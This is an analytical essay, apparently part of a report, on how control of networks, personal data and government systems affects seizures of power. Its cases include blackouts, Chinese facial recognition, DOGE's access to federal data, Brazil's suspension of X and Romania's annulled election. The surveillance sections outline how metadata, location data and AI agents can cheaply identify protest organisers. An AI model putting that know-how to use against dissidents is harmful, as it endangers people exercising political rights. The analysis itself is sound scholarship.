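| Case | Most severe cut | Deaths per million people, roughly | Who obeyed the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Almost all internet for five days, and mobile phones | 10 | The police, until they lost the streets; the army stood aside |
| Myanmar, February to April 2021 | Nearly all mobile internet for weeks | 13 | The army and police |
| Nepal, 2025 | 26 platforms for four days | 2.5 | The police; the army did not rescue the prime minister |
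| Iran, 2026 | The global internet for weeks | 75 | The security forces |

The clearest difference between the governments that survived and those that fell is that in Myanmar and Iran the armed forces kept obeying orders to attack civilians, while in Egypt and Nepal the police failed and the army would not take over from them. The severity of the blackout doesn't distinguish the two groups, because Egypt's was nearly total and Mubarak still fell. The number of deaths doesn't either, because Myanmar's army killed people at a rate not much higher than in Egypt and stayed in power.

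Sudan and Algeria fit the same pattern. Sudan's government disrupted social media for 68 days from December 2018, and Rydzak and colleagues describe how an alliance of professional unions kept the protests going. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. In Algeria, the army's commander turned against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika in late March 2019, and Bouteflika resigned a week later. By contrast, Tanzania's president stayed in office after a five-day blackout during the October 2025 election, when police shot at people in the streets.

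The shutdowns also differed in how long they lasted and how well rulers had prepared for them, but these differences are harder to interpret. Mubarak's government improvised, and businesses could not have tolerated his blackout for long. Iran had a substitute network ready, and Myanmar's army found ways to keep approved services running. Rulers who plan for months of disruption are probably also confident of their troops' loyalty, so the long shutdowns may have reflected their strength more than added to it.

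A blackout could still have helped Iran's government in a way that these comparisons can't measure. Officers deciding whether to defect want to know what other units are doing, and protesters want to know whether other cities have risen. A soldier in Shiraz who can't learn that a unit in Tabriz has refused to fire is more likely to keep firing. Nobody has shown that this happened in Iran, but it is the most plausible way for control of communications to strengthen existing obedience.

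### Interference by people without a state

Outsiders can also cause shutdowns, but so far only brief ones. In July 2025 a hacker group disrupted the internet in Sana'a, Yemen's capital, for more than an hour. That year Ukrainian hackers also hit internet providers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Engineers restored service each time, and none of the attackers had people there to exploit the outage.

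Private owners have steadier control over communications. SpaceX decides where Starlink works, and in October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The owner of a large platform could go further and delete calls to protest while leaving ordinary criticism up, as Chinese censors did in 2011. It would need only its own staff and software, and users would have trouble telling whether calls to protest were being deleted or few people were interested in protesting.

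Such an owner would be most useful to a leader attempting a self-coup, who already has an army and needs to slow opponents down. If South Korea's president had cut the networks in December 2024, the legislators who voted down martial law would probably have gathered more slowly and in smaller numbers, but they would still have known to meet at the National Assembly.

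## What control of personal and government data adds

Blackouts and censorship affect everyone in an area or on a platform. Someone who controls personal data can instead look for the few people organising the opposition and act against them one at a time, before a crowd forms.

### How records identify organisers

Phone companies record who contacted whom, when and from which mast. These records, called metadata, are useful even when encryption hides what people said. Suppose five neighbourhood groups are planning protests, and their members rarely call anyone in the other groups. If one phone contacts people in all five on the evening before every march, an analyst can find it from the metadata alone and infer that its owner is probably coordinating them.

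Location records help to identify people in a crowd. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that four points in place and time single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Officials don't always need the phone company's help to get location records. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes tools that use location data collected by advertisements in apps, with which an official can draw a circle around a protest and see where the phones inside it go afterwards. People who leave their phones at home may still appear on camera, and software can compare their faces with the photographs in an identity register.

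Group chats can reveal a gathering before it happens. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China, reports that at least three members of a WeChat group planning a vigil in Melbourne said Chinese police had questioned them or their parents in China.

Identifying organisers early saves a great deal of manpower. Suppose police need one officer for every ten marchers, so a march of 20,000 takes 2,000 officers on a single day. If 40 people are organising the march, 16 officers working in pairs, with each pair making one visit a day, can warn or detain all of them in five days. The visits also avoid a confrontation in which officers might refuse orders. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* argues that new surveillance technologies give protesters fewer opportunities to win defections from a regime's side.

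### The labour that AI saves

Finding those 40 people used to take a large staff. In 1989 East Germany's security service, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants for 16 million people. Much of their work was reading, listening and matching records, which AI systems can now do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbots can do several of the tasks that existing state surveillance systems perform, including classifying texts and analysing social networks.

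Some governments have already used AI to cut surveillance staff. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises cases that Anthropic found among users of its own models. A Chinese religious affairs intelligence office went from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities built a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile operators' data. An AI supplier that discovers such use may not be able to stop it. According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one such system also ran on models installed on its operators' own machines, so banning the account did not affect it.

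Lermen and colleagues measured the cost of unmasking people who post under false names. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the users. It correctly identified 226, for $1 to $4 a profile. At that price, a government could investigate 100,000 anonymous critics for at most $400,000. If human investigators needed five hours per critic, the same work would take about 280 people a year. The government would identify a smaller share of its critics than the AI agent did in the study, because people who have publicly linked their accounts are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

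### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study of whether such tools reduce protest is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which looks at Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. It combined nearly three million government contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city.

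A direct comparison is misleading because the places that bought the most technology also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore identified local weather conditions that tended to coincide with unrest when it was also occurring elsewhere in China, and tested whether those conditions produced less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology.

Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where both police AI and high-resolution cameras were greater by a similar amount, the effect was at least halved, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce the effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

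The size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in two of its four versions, and only at the 10 per cent level in the others. It also describes conditions that favour unrest. With average weather, the same equation implies only about 0.15 fewer incidents per prefecture every three months, against an average of 2.4, although the true reduction may be larger because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

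Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer people a year later and put a larger share of their recruits in desk jobs. This is direct evidence for the weak claim that digital control reduces the number of people a ruler needs, but this ruler already had a national police force.

### Newer evidence on surveillance and protest

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and recognition. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Protests were less common near dense clusters of cameras, but only within about 200 metres, and some seemed to move a few streets away. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially if they also had many cameras. The researchers think facial recognition lets police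 reach organisers before a protest grows. This comparison of cities has no equivalent of the weather test, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, doubt that surveillance has given China's rulers this much control. They cite the nationwide protests against Covid restrictions in 2022, and counts by the American organisation Freedom House showing that dissent kept rising as surveillance grew. They argue that unpaid wages and demolished homes still give people a reason to protest.

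The latest counts give their argument less support. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded 1,392 events from July to September 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. For the same months of 2026 it recorded 948, according to UDN's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence about surveillance. Freedom House estimates that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year, so its 2026 count covers roughly 4 per cent of the protests in those three months, and censors delete most online posts about protests. The fall could mean fewer protests or better censorship.

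People also adapt to surveillance. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found that surveillance made Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect weakened as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) reports that protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia have responded by hiding their identities and splitting into smaller actions. Protest continues, but it increasingly depends on people who can bear the risk.

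### False matches

An AI system that looks accurate in a test can still produce a list of mostly the wrong people. In the Hacker News experiment, the agent named 251 people and was wrong about 25 of them, or about one in ten. Every user in that test had a real identity for the agent to find. Organisers are rare, which makes them much harder to identify accurately.

Suppose a city of one million people has 200 organisers, and a system flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 180 organisers and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the people flagged will be organisers. Even if the system wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the other people, it will still flag more than five of them for every organiser.

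A brutal government may not care about the innocent people, but the mistakes still harm it. Officers spend most of their time on people who were no threat, and some of those people will become opponents. Punishing people at random also weakens deterrence, since staying at home no longer keeps anyone safe. Human checks could catch some errors, but they are not always carried out. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found that users often failed to follow the rules meant to keep a human in control.

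### Rulers who no longer know what people think

People who believe that the government is watching are less likely to reveal their opinions. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some first read a reminder that the government could see what they did online, which made them about 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Promising people that encryption protected their answers had no effect.

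A drop of three points is small, but it came from a single reminder in a country where most people already knew that the government watches them. The difference between the groups matters more, because the people who went quiet were well-informed, and theirs are the opinions a nervous ruler most needs to know.

Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania had one of the most feared security services in Europe, yet in December 1989 he thought a mass rally in Bucharest would show his strength. The crowd jeered him on live television, and he fled the next day. Modern surveillance might have warned him, because it can record what people do and say in private as well as what they tell officials. But surveillance gives the best warning when people don't know about it, and it deters protest only when they do, so a ruler who wants both has to accept less of each.

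### People who act on the lists

A group that has a list of people still needs someone to go to their homes. China divides its towns and villages into grids of 100 to 300 households, each with a manager who reports problems and settles disputes. Plans call for up to 1.4 million of these managers, according to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*. Watching known complainants also takes many people. AsiaNews (2026) reports that an official in Shaanxi province admitted to having more people working to stop petitioners than there were petitioners.

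Some cities now monitor low-level staff too, because they often avoid dull or risky work. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes how the sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 government contracts to study this. Grid workers have to carry phones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell in cities that introduced such monitoring. Digital tools can therefore make officials work harder, but fear of being caught idling does not mean an official will arrest a popular neighbour during a crisis.

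Carrozza and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest in countries that never had networks like China's, because their governments can now buy ready-made surveillance systems. Zhang's work suggests that these governments would get less from the systems than China does until they also hired people to act on the results.

A private owner of data, or a hacker, faces a worse version of the same problem. They could find a country's organisers but not detain them. They could publish the names, close the organisers' accounts or pass the list to a government. They could also look for secrets about judges and generals, as Montesinos did with his videotapes in Peru. Blackmail might secure their obedience without any supporters, but any victim could expose the blackmailer, who would have no police for protection.

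### The state's own databases and payments

Government databases offer more direct power than phone records, because officials act on what is in them. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in rural Chinese banks travelled to Zhengzhou to protest. Officials turned the depositors' phone health codes red, as if they had been exposed to Covid, which barred them from transport and public places. After an outcry, five officials lost their posts or were punished in other ways. The depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway that July, and plainclothes guards beat them.

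Control of payments matters to anyone who takes over a state, since soldiers and officials expect to be paid. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, Germany's central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up within days. In a modern payment system, someone with the right permissions might be able to make payments without a banker's agreement.

The best-known recent dispute over this kind of control concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Donald Trump created by executive order on 20 January 2025. Its stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and cut waste. Within weeks its staff, led by Elon Musk, had access to several of the government's most important systems.

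| Agency | What DOGE staff could reach | What the courts had decided by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | The system that pays out trillions of dollars of federal money | A New York court restricted access in February 2025 and relaxed the limits in May; a Washington court ruled for the Treasury in March 2026 |
| Office of Personnel Management | At least 14 systems, with records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal employees | A judge ruled in October 2026 that the access was unlawful, but had not yet chosen a remedy |
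| Social Security Administration | Names, birth dates, addresses and citizenship records for most Americans | The Supreme Court suspended a judge's restrictions in June 2025 and an appeals court cancelled them in April 2026; neither decided whether the access was lawful |

David Lebryk, a senior career official at the Treasury, left after clashing with DOGE staff who wanted access to the payment system. The new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then granted access after the department had hired the team and given its members security clearances. PYMNTS's *DOGE Wins Court Battle but Remains Blocked From Payment System* cites reporting that access could allow the administration to withhold money Congress had approved. Treasury officials said the access was read-only, but they later told a court that one engineer had briefly been given permission to alter a database by mistake. They found no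 sign that he had done so.

According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, 20 people received access at the personnel office, nearly always with administrator rights, and some career administrators temporarily lost theirs. An internal investigation found no evidence that DOGE staff had copied the records outside the agency.

Luhby and Sneed (2026), in *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing*, report that the government admitted in January 2026 that DOGE staff had put Social Security data on an unauthorized server outside the agency, and that it could not determine what the data included. One DOGE employee had also signed an agreement with an unnamed political group that wanted to check voter rolls and "overturn election results in certain States". The agency had seen no evidence that the group received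 any data.

Errors in such a check could affect an election. Suppose a state has 5 million voters and the records wrongly mark 1 in 200 of them, or 25,000 people, as ineligible. If all of them lost their votes and 60 per cent supported the same party, that party would lose 5,000 more votes than its opponents. This could change the result only in an extremely close race, and state and local officials would still have to remove the names.

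Critics called DOGE's actions a coup because they thought people without lawful authority had taken control of the machinery of government. The historian Timothy Snyder made this argument in February 2025, noting that Musk was unelected and held no office that entitled him to such power. The 19 states that sued also claimed Musk and DOGE had no legal power to enter the Treasury's systems, according to MeriTalk.

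Defenders replied that an elected president was managing his own branch of government through people his departments had properly hired. *Victory for President Trump’s DOGE*, by the conservative legal group ACLJ, describes the lawsuits as an attempt to obstruct Trump's campaign against waste. The Washington court ruled against the unions on narrower grounds. Because the DOGE team were Treasury employees, the Treasury had shared data only within the department, and the judge found no "final agency action" that the unions could challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). The judge did not find that every use of the data would be lawful. In July 2026 a court in Virginia refused to dismiss another privacy case over the Treasury and personnel records, according to EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment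 System Data Advances* (2026).

DOGE's access was not a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, because nobody tried to remove the president, who had authorised it. But it may have helped him remove a check on his own power. Congress decides how the government spends money, so a president who could block any payment would have taken over much of its role. In early 2025 the administration tried to freeze a wide range of federal funding by an order to agencies. Courts stopped it, and an appeals court upheld the block in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026).

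The case is good evidence that a few dozen people can gain a powerful position inside a large government very quickly, but not that they could have done so through technical skill alone. Bessent let the group into the Treasury, and other agency heads gave similar orders. Musk left the government on 30 May 2025 and was quarrelling publicly with Trump within days, but the administration kept its access to the systems.

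The courts also moved more slowly than the engineers. The ruling against the personnel office came 21 months after the access began. By then the office had withdrawn the access, and FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* notes that many of the DOGE staff had left the government. The judge, Denise Cote, wrote that any safeguard "ultimately depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce" it, and she doubted that the office's new safeguards would prevent a repeat because officials had ignored the old ones.

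## How courts, election authorities and governments push back

Many lawyers and political scientists doubt that control of communications could be enough to take a state, because nobody fully controls a network. A platform's owner needs a registered company, staff whom the police can summon, bank accounts, and internet providers willing to carry the traffic. The government of the country where a platform's users live can order providers to stop carrying it. This limits the platform's power to decide who may use it and on what terms, which the political scientist Francesco Bailo, in TechCentral's *From Trump to TikTok* (2025), compares to a country's sovereignty over its territory.

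### Brazil and X

Brazil's dispute with X escalated after the attack of 8 January 2023, when supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings in Brasília a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the investigations, ordered X to block dozens of accounts belonging to Bolsonaro's supporters. Elon Musk began attacking Moraes publicly in April 2024, and in mid-August he closed X's Brazilian office, so the court had nobody in the country to serve with an order. In *Musk's X Banned in Brazil*, the Brazilian law professors Meyer and Bustamante (2024) describe the closure as an indirect way of disobeying the court.

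On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil. The order, which Justice Zanin (2024) quotes in an opinion, would last until X had obeyed every earlier ruling, paid its fines and named a legal representative. Anyone who reached X through a VPN faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day, nearly $9,000. The order also covered app stores and VPN apps, but Moraes (2024) suspended that part the same day. A panel of five justices confirmed the suspension of X on 2 September. One of them, Luiz Fux, objected to fining people who had taken no part in the case, according to Brasil de Fato.

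After the office closed, Moraes could still reach Musk's money by treating the satellite company Starlink as part of the same business group and freezing its Brazilian accounts. Starlink at first refused to block X on its own network but complied within days. By 12 September two banks had transferred 18.35 million reais to the government, about 11 million of it from Starlink, according to Gazeta's *Musk paga multa de R$ 18,35 milhões*.

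X became available again in Brazil on 18 and 19 September after a technical change that it called inadvertent. Moraes fined it another 10 million reais. Gazeta's *Moraes mantém bloqueio do X e condiciona volta a pagamento de multa* reports that he also refused to let it return until Starlink dropped its appeals over the seized money. X eventually blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid a total of 28.6 million reais ($5.1 million), according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

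Losing the audience probably hurt Musk more than losing $5.1 million, which he could easily afford. X had 22 million users in Brazil, its biggest market in Latin America, and many of them, including Lula, had moved to Threads or Bluesky, as Sahmkow (2024) reports in *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X*. Although X was resisting court orders and not trying to take over Brazil, the case is good evidence that a state can make one of the world's richest owners obey, even after he has withdrawn his staff, if the country's providers and banks follow the court. Making Musk obey took six months from his first public attacks, and for more than a month of that time the court cut off X for millions of people who had broken no rule.

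### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court had a harder problem, because the campaign it objected to was covert and people had already voted. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent whom pollsters had barely noticed, came first in the presidential election with 22.9 per cent. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, beat the third-placed candidate by 2,740 votes to join him in the runoff. The next day President Klaus Iohannis's office said that no state body had warned him of outside interference, according to Dumitrescu's *România, la doi ani de la anularea prezidențialelor* (2026).

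The court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and other agencies. On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were voting in the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* reports that, according to the files, about 25,000 paid TikTok accounts and more than 100 influencers with over 8 million followers between them had promoted Georgescu, who declared that he had spent nothing. OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024) adds that Bogdan Peșchir, who owned an IT company, spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. The files also described cyberattacks on election bodies. The services argued that the reach and coordination of the promotion suggested a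 "state actor", and hinted at Russia without naming it.

The declassified notes contained no evidence that anyone had altered the count. According to the chronology *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026), the agency that runs the state's communications had found no malfunction in the election systems and no unauthorised change to the data. If the campaign changed the result, it did so through the content voters saw.

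Some of the original story has since weakened. In December 2024, Romanian journalists reported that tax inspectors had traced the funding for one influencer campaign that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party. The party had its own candidate and said others had hijacked its campaign. In November 2026 the new president, Nicușor Dan, said Russian interference was real but had nothing to do with the annulment. He blamed opaque funding, unlabelled advertising and platform manipulation, and cited a TikTok report that identified 27,000 coordinated accounts, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*. Dan had promised a full official report, but by 3 December 2026 he had changed or abandoned his deadline at least six times.

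Prosecutors charged Georgescu in 2025 with offences against the constitutional order, but a Bucharest appeal court later ruled that they had obtained much of their evidence illegally, according to *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l'annullamento delle elezioni* in La Verità, an Italian newspaper critical of the annulment. Georgescu's complaint to the European Court of Human Rights failed in March 2025 on a technical ground, because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature and Romania's president is not part of one.

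Nobody has established how many votes the promotion won for Georgescu. He would have missed the runoff if about 350,000 of his 2.1 million voters had chosen lower-placed candidates, so the promotion would have had to win him roughly a sixth of his votes to get him into the runoff. That is plausible for a candidate few people had heard of, since biased search results and television coverage have had their largest measured effects on obscure candidates and new parties.

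The rerun in May 2025 suggests that most of Georgescu's support was real. The election bureau had barred him in March, but George Simion, a nationalist who had his backing, won 41 per cent in the first round, compared with 37 per cent for the two men together in November. Dan, then mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff by 53.6 per cent to 46.4. Anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote, and some people the TikTok campaign won over in 2024 may have stayed with the nationalists, so the comparison can't measure the campaign's original effect.

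### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law when a majority of all members of parliament ask for it, so his opponents knew they did not have to prove anything and needed only 151 votes in the 300-member chamber.

The speaker, Woo Won-shik, used his YouTube channel to call members to the National Assembly and urge soldiers and police to remain calm, according to Arab News' *South Korean parliament votes to defy president*. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed live video from his car for nearly 23 minutes. He asked citizens to come to help legislators get in, and was still filming when he climbed over the fence. At 11.28 p.m. the army announced controls on the media and a ban on political activity but took no immediate steps to enforce them,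 according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*.

At 12.24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, according to The Korea Times (2024). Staff blocked the corridors with furniture, and some sprayed fire extinguishers at the troops. Members shouted at Woo to hurry, but he insisted on following procedure, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*. At 1.02 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The soldiers soon began to withdraw, and at 4.29 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply (Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*).

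If the troops had kept out another 40 of those members, the vote would have failed. The troops had rifles and helicopters, and commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag legislators out of the chamber, but they did not do it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

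Live video from phones helped bring citizens to the National Assembly, and it let officers and members of Yoon's own party watch legislators climbing fences and soldiers holding back. But television carried similar pictures, so nobody can say how much the phones added. To keep the scene from the public, Yoon would have had to silence the broadcasters as well.

### Deciding in time

Parliament could act within three hours because the law required only a vote. Courts usually have to establish facts, and a seizure of power may be over before they do. The ruling against DOGE's access to American personnel records, for example, came 21 months after the access began.

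Brazil's electoral court tried to move faster during the 2026 presidential campaign. Lula's campaign complained that Meta's AI image generator refused to produce pictures of him but produced them of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. A judge found a fault in the tool but no evidence that it was deliberate or systematic, according to *TSE determina isonomia após IA da Meta barrar imagens de Lula* (2026). He still ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally in its feeds, recommendations and search results, because nobody could repair a failure from the last days of the campaign once people had voted.

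On 18 October he gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had complied (TNOnline, *TSE dá 24h para Meta comprovar igualdade na distribuição de conteúdo eleitoral*, 2026). On 22 October another judge gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they distributed political content (Xinhua, *Brazil's electoral court seeks explanations from Meta, X ahead of runoff*, 2026). The runoff took place on 25 October. On 10 November the court fined Meta about $1.3 million for missing its deadlines (Vargas, *Brazil Court Fines Meta US$1.3 Million*, 2026).

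Fines of this size would not deter an owner who wanted to choose a president. In October the court threatened Meta with a fine of 500,000 reais a day, rising to 1 million (about $200,000) if the company did not prove that it had complied. Meta's revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so it takes in the higher sum in about half a minute. The threat of suspension is much more serious, but suspending a platform in the last week of a campaign also cuts off every candidate who relies on it.

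Quick orders can also leave platforms with conflicting instructions. In September 2026 an electoral judge told platforms to remove posts accusing Flávio Bolsonaro of planning to strip Our Lady of Aparecida of her title as Brazil's patron saint. One Supreme Court justice suspended the order and another restored it, according to Estado de Minas' *Fux dá 24h para redes removerem posts sobre Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), and the platforms had to reverse course each time.

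Brazil has also tried to avoid the delay. A Supreme Court ruling of June 2025 requires platforms to immediately remove content that promotes anti-democratic acts, without waiting for a court order (The Jakarta Post's *Brazil makes social media directly liable for illegal content* (2025)). This saves time, but it lets the platform's owner decide first which political speech is illegal, and the owner may be the person the law needs to restrain.

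### Safeguards that can be abused

A court that can cancel an election to stop a takeover could use the same power to protect a government that has lost. Romania's annulment kept Iohannis, who had declassified the files, in office beyond the end of his term, until he resigned in February 2025. Georgescu and Simion called the annulment a coup. Two months earlier, the same court had barred another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, from standing, partly because of her public statements about the EU and NATO.

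In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe, published advice on when courts may annul elections. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) stresses that the advice covers general standards and does not examine the facts of the Romanian case. The commission concluded that a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, where irregularities may have affected the outcome, and that clear rules should limit its power to act without a complaint. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) reports that the commission also said classified intelligence should not be the only basis for such a decision. Romania's court published its reasons, but two years later the public still lacks a full account of who paid for the campaign and who directed it.

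The political scientist Sergiu Mișcoiu told Adevărul that Romanians used to distrust mainly parties and governments, and that since the annulment this distrust has spread to the Constitutional Court and the election authorities. In a later crisis, soldiers and voters are less likely to side with a court if they regard it as partisan.

Annulment gives hostile outsiders a second way to do harm. A group that can't get its own candidate elected could buy thousands of easily detected fake accounts to promote a rival, and hope that a court cancels the rival's victory once they are discovered. To guard against this, a court would need to know who was behind the accounts, and finding out usually takes much longer than the two weeks between rounds of voting.

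Brazil's suspension of X raised similar worries about the power of one man, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. Meyer and Bustamante accept that billionaires should obey the law, but object that he was running about 20 inquiries himself, in a court that acted as both investigator and judge. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee goes further, arguing that his takedown orders often targeted critics of the court and applied worldwide.

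### When the government is on the owner's side

Brazil's court had the advantage of President Lula's support. A court would find it harder to act against a platform allied with the president, but it could still succeed. In March 2022, while Bolsonaro was president and relied heavily on Telegram, Moraes ordered providers to block it, and Telegram met his demands within two days.

Pressure on a platform's owner can also help a ruler silence opponents. Meyer and Bustamante note that X, which fought Brazil's court in public, agreed to suspend accounts linked to President Erdoğan's opponents in Turkey. X had similar things to lose in both countries, so what such pressure is used for depends on who controls the courts and regulators.

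A foreign government can also side with the owner. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing Bolsonaro's prosecution and the court's orders to American platforms, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes. The court still convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup that September, though a smaller or poorer country might have given in.

The sale of TikTok's American business is the clearest recent case of a government influencing who owns a platform. In April 2024 Congress, worried that China could use the app for spying or propaganda, passed a law requiring its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the business by 19 January 2025. If ByteDance did not sell, the law would penalise app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and TikTok went offline for part of a day.

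Trump then took office and ordered his officials not to enforce the law, renewing the order several times over the next year. During that year he could have ended TikTok's American business just by letting the order expire. He could also reject any buyer, because under the law the president decides whether a sale has cut the Chinese owner's control sufficiently.

The sale of TikTok's American business closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. Oracle, a software company whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, became responsible for securing the data and the ranking algorithm. The new company planned to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Some users soon complained that the app was hiding videos critical of the government. TikTok blamed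 a power failure at a data centre.

Supporters of the TikTok sale can point out that an elected Congress made the law, the courts reviewed it, and the new owners answer to American judges. An owner's friendship with a president does not prove that the feed is biased. *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) argues that a very small number of companies and authoritarians have captured modern communications. The TikTok case supports a more limited concern. The law let one official, the president, choose when to enforce it and which buyers were acceptable, and a president who wanted a friendly platform could use that power without breaking any rule. Hungary's government did something comparable when it exempted the merger of more than 400 friendly outlets from competition review.

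### Whom each safeguard can stop

| Safeguard | Sitting government | Military faction | Private owner | Hackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a platform and seizing money | Rarely, because officials have to carry out the order | No, because it doesn't depend on owning a platform | Yes, within weeks, if the state is not on the owner's side | No, because they have no company to punish |
| Forcing a sale | No, and it may choose the buyer | No | Yes, but slowly | No |
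| Annulling an election | Yes, if the court is independent | No, because it doesn't need votes | Yes, if the owner is working through a candidate | Yes, though an annulment may be what they want |
| A parliamentary vote to end emergency rule | Yes, if soldiers let members vote | Only if the rest of the army obeys parliament | No | No |

These safeguards work best against a private owner acting alone, who has the most property within a court's reach and no armed force. Against hackers, repairing the system and warning the public will usually do more than any legal order. A military faction has already decided to ignore the law, so a ruling can weaken it only by swaying officers who have not yet taken sides.

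For a sitting government, the result depends on whether the people who carry out orders respect the court or parliament more than the ruler. After President Kais Saied froze Tunisia's parliament in 2021, soldiers kept its speaker outside the locked gates. The country had no constitutional court to hear a complaint because politicians had failed for years to agree on its judges.

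## Whether popular resistance works without open networks

A ruler whom no court or parliament can stop, like Tunisia's president in 2021, still depends on many people who could refuse to cooperate. If control of networks kept them from refusing together, a small group would need its own supporters much less.

### How refusal defeats a takeover

Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Germany in March 1920 failed because people and institutions refused to cooperate. The central bank would not give him money, and senior civil servants would not carry out his orders. The trade unions called a general strike, and about 12 million people stopped work, leaving Berlin without trains, electricity or newspapers. Kapp fled after four days because he could not govern.

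The best-known account of why such resistance works comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they argue that non-violent campaigns succeed mainly because more people can join them than can join an armed rebellion. A large campaign can disrupt the economy, survive arrests and change its tactics. It also causes defections among the soldiers, officials and business owners who kept the ruler in place.

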